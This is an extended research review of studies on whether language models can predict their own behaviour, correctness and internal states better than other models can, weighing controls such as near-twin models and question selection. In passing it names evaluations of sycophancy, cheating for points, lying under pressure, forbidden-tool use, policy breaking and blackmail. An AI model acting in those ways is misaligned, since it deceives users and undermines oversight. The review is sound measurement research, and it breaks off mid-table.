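In this experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a target model to describe it, and scored every answer against the original target, which they kept fixed. Fine-tuning changed the copies, so they were not strictly describing themselves, and Li and colleagues admit that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. The difference hardly matters for understanding the original model, but it matters more for testing whether a model knows itself as it is now.

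Belinda Li points out that training a model to explain its own behaviour may change that behaviour so much that the explanations it learned are no longer true. The trainer can update the labels continually, update them periodically, or keep the old ones and hope that the behaviour doesn't change much. Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuning had slightly changed how their models behaved, so they used the changed behaviour as ground truth, both for the model itself and for the other models they trained to predict it.

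Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because training would have to arrive at a model whose behaviour stays the same when it learns to predict that behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to agree, then measured the tendency again. Gemma-4-31B's tendency barely changed, and its predictions correlated at about 0.95 with its new behaviour and 0.94 with its old. Llama-3.3-70B's tendency changed about five times as much.

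They warn that scoring a model against its old behaviour overstates its self-knowledge. This fits their result for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.95 against its old behaviour and 0.85 against its new behaviour, but Llama scored 0.74 against the old and 0.93 against the new. The choice of target can therefore change the score by 0.1 or 0.2, and the direction is hard to predict.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by making the model's behaviour easier to predict. If the model in the animal example says "cat" 95% of the time after training, someone who always guesses "a" will be right at least 95% of the time instead of 70%, without having learned anything about the model. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar effect on a test of demographic bias. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour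 and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. They count only the remaining 0.29 as specific to the model. When they trained Llama on questions like those of Binder and colleagues, almost nothing remained on the bias test after the same subtraction.

Asking a question can also change the target, if the target is a state in the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, including how happy or interested a model seemed, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They had fairly good evidence that the probes measured something relevant. For example, pushing the activations towards "happy" usually led to responses that an outside judge found happier. They then held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and asked it after every turn to rate its state from 0 to 9. They kept the ratings out of the conversation so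 that one question could not affect the next.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading from before the question. Even in the cases with a significant positive relationship, that reading explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings on average. Readings taken just as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. A tester who used the later reading would see much better evidence of self-knowledge from the same models and ratings.

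Asking the question seems to shift the reading. Martorell and Bianchi compared the reading at the start of the model's answer with the reading at the start of its next ordinary reply, and found a typical difference of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response had an equally large effect, so the shift is probably not specific to questions about feelings. A behavioural test can avoid this problem by running the object-level prompt in a separate conversation, but not when the state exists only in the conversation where the tester asks about it.

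## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

A model's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour means little until it is compared with another model's accuracy in predicting the same behaviour. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 and found some evidence that a model judged its own knowledge better than a second model trained on the same data did. Binder and colleagues extended the comparison to many kinds of behaviour in 2024, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since replaced all four, but researchers still argue about the results.

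### Training models to predict themselves

The prompts came from twelve datasets, six for training and six for testing. The test tasks included continuing a list of animals, completing a sentence and answering a multiple-choice exam question. The questions about a model's answer covered its second character, whether a number was odd or even, whether the answer was "either B or D" and whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking option.

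Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the unseen datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. These averages mix yes-or-no questions with questions that have dozens of possible answers, so it's easier to judge whether another model can match 49% than whether 49% is good.

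Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of a Llama model that had been trained to predict itself, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had received. GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses with 31.8% accuracy, about 17 points below Llama's own score, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. Llama's advantage was not explained by greater skill at the prediction task, because it predicted GPT-4o's responses with only 36.6% accuracy, against GPT-4o's 49.4%. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

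GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, still 13 points below Llama's predictions of itself, so too little training probably doesn't explain the gap. In their online post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the team adds that self-prediction levelled off in a similar way in experiments they had not reported. They suggest that self-prediction training mainly teaches a model to use information it already has, while an outsider has to learn the other model's habits from examples.

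Binder and colleagues chose test prompts on which the responses were about equally varied before and after training, to check that training had not just made the models more predictable. The models still predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

### Calibration and changed behaviour

The training data contained only each model's most likely answer. Binder and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions also reflected how likely the other answers were. Using 1,000 prompts, they measured the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual rates at temperature 1. For second characters on the animal task, Llama's average gap was 23.0 points without training, 8.7 after self-prediction training and 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

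The self-trained models were also fairly well calibrated about their second and third most likely answers. Results for other properties were similar for GPT-4o but weaker for Llama. A commenter on the online summary noticed that GPT-4o's calibration curve barely differed from the untrained model's for answers with a likelihood of 40% or less.

We would expect good calibration if the model predicts its response by working one out. If its activations represent several animals in proportion to their probabilities, later layers can add up the probabilities of those that share a second letter, even if the model has had no training on probabilities.

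A trained model might instead have memorised facts about itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts too, but the new data contained no questions about its behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

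The difference varied with the property being predicted. When GPT-4o predicted whether its choice would fit some ethical stance, its predictions matched its new behaviour in 76% of cases and its old behaviour in 24%. For the second character of its response, the figures were 33.8% and 23.7%. If the model had only memorised its old habits, its predictions would have matched its old behaviour more often. The result is weaker evidence of privileged access because it compares GPT-4o with its earlier version rather than with another model. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would probably not have changed in the same way.

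### Where the advantage disappears

Even after training, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer on some properties, such as the third word of its response. The models also predicted poorly when the answer depended on a long response, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write.

Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with opinions in the prompt. Models predicted their own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and other models predicted it with 76.5% accuracy. That 74.5% is much higher than Llama's 48.5% on the main test, but it is worse evidence of self-knowledge because the other models did just as well. If the researchers had asked only about sycophancy, they would have concluded that these models had no privileged access to their behaviour.

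The training mostly failed to transfer to the other tests of self-knowledge. These included the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, and a test of whether copies of a model can coordinate. The models improved on only one task, which resembled the training questions.

Binder and colleagues made a narrower claim in the version they published at a 2025 conference than in the original. They use "introspection" only for a model's privileged access to its own behaviour, and they concede in a footnote that another model's failure to predict a fact about that behaviour doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the training data.

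### Does self-simulation count?

These successes and failures fit self-simulation, the mechanism Binder and colleagues suggest. A model can compute a short response internally and extract a letter from it in a single pass through its layers. It would have much more trouble with a story, where each word depends on the ones before it. Self-simulation remains a guess, because all the evidence is behavioural.

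In the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a commenter called Thane suggested a more ordinary explanation. One question gives the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asks what the third letter of the model's response would be if it were asked for the next country. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to ignore the hypothetical and answer "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" That takes two silent steps, but so does naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which few people would call introspection.

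The team agreed that the words "if you were asked" don't matter. They argued that any capable model with the right facts can name the president's mother, but no fact about the world determines which country a model will name after Fiji. One model may say Honduras and another Togo. Even after training on thousands of one model's choices, a second model predicts them poorly.

Another commenter offered an analogy from statistics. If you split a dataset in half and fit a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one. But nobody would call linear regression introspective for predicting another linear model best.

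The team also argued that people learn about themselves by simulation. Imagining yourself at the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling it would kill one person to save five, may teach you something about your values. This comparison fits the question "Would you have chosen the more wealth-seeking option?" better than it fits questions about second letters, because the first at least concerns the model's priorities.

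The test seems to show that a model's answers contain information about its behaviour that the outsider lacked, but not that the model treats this as information about itself. One way to check would be to drop the hypothetical and ask for the second letter of the next animal in a list. If the model's answers matched its behaviour just as well, it would not need a concept of itself to pass the test.

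Even if self-simulation counts as introspection, it may not be the kind people want. A third commenter pointed out that questions about a model's own behaviour become trivial if the model can call itself, but that this wouldn't help with questions about its welfare or true preferences.

### What models know about grammar

Song and colleagues reached a negative conclusion when they studied grammatical knowledge in 21 open models, which had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and which they did not fine-tune. Linguists have long relied on people's intuitions about which sentences sound right, so the researchers wanted to know whether asking a model works the same way.

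Each item was a pair of sentences that differed in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The ground truth was the model's preference in its output probabilities:

Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences. For the self-report, the experimenters showed the model both sentences, asked which was better and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They asked twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and averaged the results:

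Reported preference = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 80% when the correct sentence comes first and 60% when it comes second. The differences in log probability between the correct and incorrect answers are about 1.39 and −0.41, and the reported preference is their average, 0.49. The model favours "1" in both orders, but averaging removes most of this bias and leaves a mild preference for the correct sentence.

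Song and colleagues then calculated how strongly each model's reported preferences correlated with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. They focused on 294 of about 1,050 pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all models gave the same answer, because such pairs give a model little chance to show special knowledge of itself.

The models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance under both methods, so they seem to have understood the questions. But a model's reported preferences never correlated above 0.25 with its own direct preferences, and this correlation wasn't significantly higher than the one with related models' direct preferences. It was significantly higher than the correlation with unrelated models' direct preferences, by about 0.03.

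Some of the models were very similar versions of OLMo, trained on the same data in a different order. On average, an OLMo model's reported preferences had a correlation of 0.134 with its own direct preferences and 0.145 with those of the other OLMo models.

A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text, such as "base" or "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their". Wikipedia and news sentences like this have an obvious answer, so the researchers added nonsense sentences and strings of random words, where models had more room to differ. Among the OLMo models, the self-advantage was largest on random words, with correlations of 0.188 for the same model and 0.180 for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

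Song and colleagues conclude that the answers contain real information about language, but that this information differs from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities to sentences. They found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities, though they accept that larger, closed models might do better.

### Model similarity as a confound

Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and Song and colleagues suggest that this could explain earlier positive results. A hypothetical near-twin of Llama, trained on the same data in a different order, could predict which country Llama would name next by choosing one itself. If the twin also scored 48%, their shared habits would explain Llama's advantage over GPT-4o without any need for privileged access.

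Binder and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions by other OpenAI models or models from another company. They did not test a near-identical model, and OpenAI has not said how closely GPT-4 and GPT-4o are related. They chose pairs that behaved differently, which makes any advantage in self-prediction easier to detect but does not rule out that the other model did worse only because it differed from the model it was predicting.

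The twin's success wouldn't show that Llama lacks access to itself, either. If two models behave almost identically, one model's accurate reports about itself will also be nearly accurate about the other. Song and colleagues try to account for this by using regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much agreement to expect from similarity alone. They measure similarity by the correlation between two models' direct preferences, then check whether a model's reports match its own preferences more closely than similarity would predict.

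This method can miss introspection. Suppose a model's reports are a noisy copy of its own direct preferences, with a correlation of 0.2. We should expect the reports to correlate 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with the preferences of another model whose similarity to the first is 0.9, and 0.10 with those of a model whose similarity is 0.5. The first model, with a similarity of 1 to itself and a correlation of 0.2, falls on the same straight line. The regression would therefore find no extra agreement, even though the reports came entirely from the model's own preferences.

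In the actual results, reports agreed with the preferences of less similar models more than the line in this example would predict. This suggests that the reports draw on knowledge most models share, such as the rules of English. But among models with at least 70 billion parameters, this excess was significant only on Wikipedia text, so the evidence against a noisy copy is weaker for them. Comparing twins avoids the regression, but the OLMo twins had such similar preferences that even a true self-advantage would have been tiny.

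Li and colleagues' work on explaining activations also suggests that similarity matters. Close relatives of the target described its features about as well as its own trained copy did. The same was true for describing the target's full activations, where the trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, Llama-3-8B scored 49.3 and Qwen3-8B scored only 21.1.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even when those models are stronger. The other models had given the same original answer, which is a useful control. But none of them came from the same family as the model being predicted, so explanations from a closely related model might have helped just as much.

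Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, and attributes this to access to the abstractions they have learned. On this reading, a model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour without any awareness of how it processes a question. A second model that had learned nearly the same abstractions would presumably share most of that advantage in predicting the first.

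### Did each outsider get a fair chance?

The two studies differ in so many ways that their results do not directly conflict.

| | Binder and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30,000 examples for each predictor | None |
| Task | Predict a property of a response | Choose a sentence or next word |
| Ground truth | Mainly the response at temperature 0 | Differences in log probability |
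| Comparison model | A different model trained on the target's behaviour | Untrained models, including near-twins |
| What changes in the comparison | The model making the prediction | The model whose preferences serve as ground truth |
| Self-advantage | About 17 points for Llama and 13 for GPT-4o | None found |

Neither study found much self-knowledge in untrained models. In Binder and colleagues' test, only GPT-4o did better before training than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. However, untrained models predicted themselves better than others on average in Naphade and colleagues' broader set of tasks. The main disagreement is therefore about how to interpret a self-advantage that appears after training.

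Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour as much as they trained Llama to predict its own. But they asked both models about "your response", so GPT-4o had to learn that "you" meant Llama. When a commenter raised this, the team agreed that it might have made GPT-4o's predictions worse. They had assumed that enough training would fix the problem but hadn't tested this. An easy check would be to call the target "model X" in every question, even when a model is predicting itself.

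The outsider also had to predict Llama's behaviour on kinds of tasks it had never seen Llama do. This probably helped the insider, though the insider also predicted better on the datasets used for training. Blandfort and Pawar argue that any outsider trained on a limited number of examples is a weaker control than the actual behaviour of other models.

Song and colleagues check a model's reports against different models' probabilities, rather than asking one model to predict another. Including nearly identical models makes this a demanding comparison, but the prompts may not give a model a fair chance to show self-knowledge. Five of the eight grammar prompts ask about English, for example whether a sentence is grammatical, and only three ask which sentence the model would produce. The main analysis averages over all eight, so it could hide a small self-advantage that appears only when the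 question is about the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the cross-training test to another question, whether a model can predict if an edit to its input will change its behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. They trained models to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour, and another model given the same training did equally well at predicting them.

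In Li and colleagues' similar test, where the edit removed a hint from the prompt, the trained copy of the target clearly beat the outsider. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of items, because Karvonen and colleagues filtered out changes with no coherent cause, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a small rewording. Behaviour with an understandable cause is easier for any model to predict, while a model is most likely to have an advantage in predicting its own arbitrary choices of names, animals and countries. But Karvonen and colleagues' overall conclusions didn't change when they put the excluded items back, so filtering may not be the whole explanation.

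## Does the choice of tasks and questions decide the result?

The choice of test items can create or hide a self-advantage. This is easiest to see when a model predicts whether it will answer a question correctly. Models tend to get the same questions right, so an outsider can often predict a model's success without special knowledge of that model.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

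Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a trivia question. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates had an AUC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUC was 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, so the choice of task greatly affected the result even within this one skill.

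A model could get these scores just by judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem and tested it with two smaller models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data. A correctly answered 650 test questions that B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong. If the estimates reflected only general difficulty, both models should have been more confident about the same group of questions. Instead, each model was more confident about the questions that only it got right. A's estimates averaged 46% for the questions only A got right and 41% for those only B got right, while B's averaged 48% for its own group and 41% for A's.

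This doesn't require privileged access, because each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers and could have learned from it which subjects it was strong in. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained both models on the same record. When the record was B's, B did better than A, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846. When the record was A's, both scored 0.863.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the same kind of comparison with newer models and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was right about Llama 84.4% of the time, and Llama was right about itself 80.7%. Qwen has more of the relevant knowledge, so it is better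 at judging Llama's answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the figures were 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama.

It is hard to learn much from the question-only accuracies. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so neither predictor beats the most-common-answer baseline. The AUCs are more informative. Qwen predicted both models' answers with a higher AUC than Llama did, but its lead was 0.031 for its own answers and only 0.006 for Llama's. In the two other pairs of models for which Xiao and colleagues give question-only AUCs, the better predictor's lead was also slightly larger for its own answers. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they reversed when the predictors could see the answers. But they are also roughly what we would expect if models had a real self-advantage on only a minority of questions.

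### How agreement can hide an advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this is what happens. They trained linear probes rather than asking models for predictions. The first probe used a model's activations at the end of a question, before it started to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct. The second probe predicted whether that same model's answer would be correct, but used the activations of a different model that had read the same question.

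They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage in predicting its success. Gemma's activations did slightly better than other models' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions. But they were usually the best for predicting the other models' success too, so they may represent difficulty better.

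On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Suppose a model and an outsider each predict whether the model will correctly answer 1,000 questions. The two models agree on 800 of them, and there the predictions are equally accurate. On the other 200, the model's own predictions are 5 percentage points more accurate, which amounts to 10 extra correct predictions. Over the whole test, its advantage is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, which is easy to miss. If the outsider is also a better judge of difficulty and gains 2 points on the 800 shared questions, it comes out ahead by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points. (The example uses accuracy because AUCs for separate groups of questions can't be averaged in this way.)

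This dilution probably gets worse as models improve. Two models that each get 95% of questions right can disagree on at most 10% of them, which would reduce the overall advantage to half a point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

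Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The table comes from a version of their analysis that also included a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. Each figure is the AUC for the model's own activations minus the AUC for the best outsider's activations.

| Model whose success is predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
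| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

An advantage appeared on factual questions but not on the mathematics questions in GSM1K, though GSM1K had only 142 to 216 contested questions per pair of models. Among the factual datasets, all the gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving facts from memory.

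Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score rather than 5 points of AUC. If the outsider's AUC is 0.50, for example, a model closes 5% of the distance by reaching 0.525. Their figures also imply that the three smaller models' own activations had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the contested factual questions, where 0.5 is chance. At the best layers, the AUCs were about 0.53 to 0.59.

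### Is the comparison fair to the outsider?

Selecting disagreements may itself put the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose an outsider can predict perfectly which questions it will get right but has no information about the target. Since the two models agree on 80% of questions, its best strategy is to assume the target will get the same questions right. That assumption is correct for 80% of all questions but wrong for every disagreement. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and then scored them on the disagreements, so an outsider's probe could have learned this rule. The target could then score higher even if its own activations held no information about its success.

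Something like this may have happened with Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA. The published figures imply an AUC of about 0.48 for its own activations and 0.46 for the best outsider's. Both are below chance, and Qwen's advantage seems to come from the outsider being further below.

Ashuach and colleagues discuss a different objection, that contested questions are harder. They reply that harder questions would lower all the scores equally, whereas the outsiders' scores fell much more. But we would also expect the outsiders' scores to fall more if the selection of questions had handicapped them.

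The null result in mathematics partly answers this concern. Ashuach and colleagues selected those questions in the same way, yet the outsiders did about as well as the target, so selecting disagreements doesn't automatically produce an advantage. However, the selection can mislead an outsider's probe only if the outsider's activations hold information about its own success, and in mathematics they may hold very little. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens, but their mathematical solutions could run to 2,048, and the activations at the end of the question may not reveal whether a long solution will contain a mistake. The selection could therefore handicap outsiders on factual questions but not in mathematics.

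Even so, the handicap seems to exist only if some model has information about its own factual recall beyond general difficulty. The experiment is decent evidence that such information exists, but a poor measure of how much each target has. A fairer test might select questions on which the target and a second model disagree, and use a third model as the outsider. The third model's results would match the target's on roughly half of these questions, so relying on them would neither help nor hurt.

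### Asking models how confident they are

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked models about contested factual questions instead of probing them, and found no self-knowledge. They tested 20 models on six benchmarks, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a model could answer without a supporting passage. If models know their own abilities, then when Claude says yes and Gemini says no, Claude should do better on that question.

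Moran and Whiting measured this for every pair of models, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and the effect vanished among models with similar overall accuracy. The average was higher on mathematics, at 0.072, but that effect came from comparing models trained to reason with models that weren't. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

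The models' confidence did carry some information about their success, but most of it was shared across models. On SQuAD, the models more often answered a question correctly when they were generally more confident about it, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The average confidence of all the models also predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success on SQuAD better than Haiku's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.62.

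Ashuach and colleagues found a self-advantage on facts, but Moran and Whiting didn't. The two studies used different models and questions. They also measured different things, since a probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use when it says "yes" or "no". In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a different task to test whether models could act on their confidence without reporting it. Models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of this ability, though Ackerman still calls it limited.

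### The four tasks of Introspect-Bench

The benchmark that Naphade and colleagues built, Introspect-Bench, has about 200 items for each of four tasks:

- **Kth word:** the model predicts a particular word of its response to a creative-writing prompt, such as the third.
- **Ethical dilemmas:** the model predicts how likely it is to choose each of two options after reasoning step by step.
- **Prompt recognition:** the model sees one of its own responses and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases.
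- **Clues:** the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

The main text and the appendix differ on some details. The word to predict is one of the first ten in the main text and one of the first three in the appendix, which should be easier. There are five candidate prompts in the main text and three in the appendix. The lowest score for choosing among them was 36%, which is far above chance with five options (20%) but barely above it with three (33%).

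The published results list ten models and have a separate row called "Self Introspection".

| Task | Lowest and highest of the ten models | Average of the ten | "Self Introspection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kth word | 38.2% to 60.4% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Ethical dilemmas | 54.1% to 70.3% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Prompt recognition | 36.3% to 60.7% | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Clues | 91.0% to 99.2% | 95.3% | 94.4% |

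The ten models' scores probably measure how well each model predicted the others, although Naphade and colleagues discuss them as if they measured introspection. If they were self-prediction scores, their average should be close to the "Self Introspection" figure, but on the dilemmas that figure is too high. Even if the study's eleventh model, which is missing from the list, had scored 100%, the average would be only 65.9%.

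If this is right, models predicted themselves better than other models did on the first two tasks, by about 2 and 6 points, and worse on the other two, by about 4 points and 1 point. Across all the tasks, Naphade and colleagues report a self-advantage that chance would produce only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The result is notable because they hadn't trained any of the models for these tasks. But they describe a comparison with the average outsider, and a model that predicts itself better than the average outsider does may still do worse than the best one.

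The advantage on the dilemmas may also come partly from how Naphade and colleagues selected them. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. A model that tends to assume others would choose as it does will do badly on items selected because its choices differ from theirs. These two models had the second- and third-lowest scores on the dilemmas.

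Naphade and colleagues also checked whether a model's prediction was closer to its eventual choice than the answer it gave without reasoning. GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer. This could show that the model knew where its reasoning would lead, but a more cautious prediction might produce the same result. For example, a model might give option A a probability of 95% when it answers immediately and 70% after reasoning. On the measure they used, a prediction of 50%, which requires no self-knowledge, would be closer to the final answer than the immediate answer was.

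### Do these tasks measure one ability?

Naphade and colleagues conclude that their tasks measure distinct capabilities, because a model that does well on one may do badly on another. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average mainly because it scored 61% on prompt recognition, where the next best model scored 47%. Llama 3.3 70B led on the first two tasks. The clue task hardly separates the models, since they all scored above 90%. It may also test something other than self-knowledge, because any competent guesser can find a word from ten good clues.

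The correlations between tasks, calculated from the ten models' published scores, range from 0.56 for the Kth-word and dilemma tasks to −0.30 for prompt recognition and clues. With only ten models, none is clearly different from zero, but several of the true correlations could still be quite strong. If the scores measure how well models predict each other, we can't use them to determine whether self-knowledge is one ability or several. Binder and colleagues' training did not transfer to most other tests of self-knowledge, which is better evidence that it is several abilities.

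### Do the models' responses really differ?

If all models respond to an item in the same way, an outsider can predict the target's response by predicting its own. Naphade and colleagues say their items avoid this, and support the claim by measuring how similar the models' responses were. They used a program that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. A similarity of 1 means the same direction. For each item, they measured the similarity between the two most similar responses from the 11 models, then averaged across items. They treat the resulting averages as low agreement: 0.83 for the Kth-word task, 0.94 for the dilemmas, 0.88 for prompt recognition and 0.77 for the clues.

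Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses to the same open-ended prompts and took this as evidence that models are worryingly alike. Responses to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Their averages aren't directly comparable with Naphade and colleagues' figures, because 11 models form 55 pairs and the closest pair will be more similar than the average one, but a similarity of 0.94 still suggests little variety.

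High similarity doesn't prove that the responses share an idea, either. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which is enough to give them a high score on this measure. Naphade and colleagues' figures therefore neither support nor refute their claim.

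The similarity of whole responses is also a poor guide to whether an outsider can predict the right answer. Two models could write almost identical paragraphs about a dilemma and choose opposite options, or write very different stories that both start with "The". Counting how often two models choose the same option or produce the same Kth word would be a more direct check.

### Which questions belong in the test?

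Every score is an average over some distribution of prompts. If a vocabulary test uses words drawn at random from a dictionary, the score estimates how much of the dictionary a person knows. Nobody has a list of the questions a model could answer about itself, or an agreed way of weighting them. Binder and colleagues' models beat outsiders at predicting many of their own choices but not their own sycophancy, so a different mix of questions could make their average advantage large or eliminate it. Karvonen and colleagues took many of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. That makes their null result more relevant to ordinary use, but everyday requests aren't a representative sample of what a model might know about itself.

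Many other benchmarks have a similar problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 27% included at least some items chosen for convenience. A definition of introspection usually specifies what would count as a success, but not which questions to ask.

When a test has a practical purpose, the purpose can settle which questions to use. A company that wants to warn users about likely mistakes needs predictions that work on ordinary questions, and a general sense of which questions are hard may be enough. Another company might want to send each question to whichever of two models will answer it correctly. If the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, the choice of model matters only for the other 20%, so the company should test for self-knowledge on those.

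## Does the wording of the question, or what the model is shown, change the result?

After choosing which behaviour to ask about, testers still have to phrase the question and decide what the model sees before it answers. Blandfort and Pawar varied both while keeping the behaviour the same, so their results show how much each choice matters.

They asked models about their tendencies rather than single responses. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly, and a user then insists on a different option. They measured how often each model gave up its correct answer in each exam subject and asked it to predict those rates. The other eight evaluations covered exam accuracy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, breaking company policy as an airline agent, passing airline customers to a human, and extreme scenarios such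 as blackmail.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives up 10%, 20% and 30% of its correct answers in three subjects. If it predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, it gets a perfect score of 1, because it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives up more answers. If it predicts 0% for every subject, it scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar separately recorded how far the predictions were too high or too low overall.

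They tested fifteen prediction methods on twelve model entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning on and off. For each model and evaluation, they estimated how well two repeated measurements of the same rates would correlate. The square root of that correlation is the noise ceiling, the score a perfect predictor could reach, so a correlation of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. They dropped combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71 and those in which the model never misbehaved, which left 93 of 108.

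A tester who tries twenty wordings and reports the best one will probably overstate what models know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore chose their prompt settings on one set of conditions and scored them once on another. Before scoring, they wrote down thirteen predictions. Nine held, one partly held and three failed.

### Descriptions, records and exact questions

The table shows the average correlations for the main methods. The analyst is Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same records as the model it was predicting.

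| What the predictor sees | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Average of other models about themselves | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
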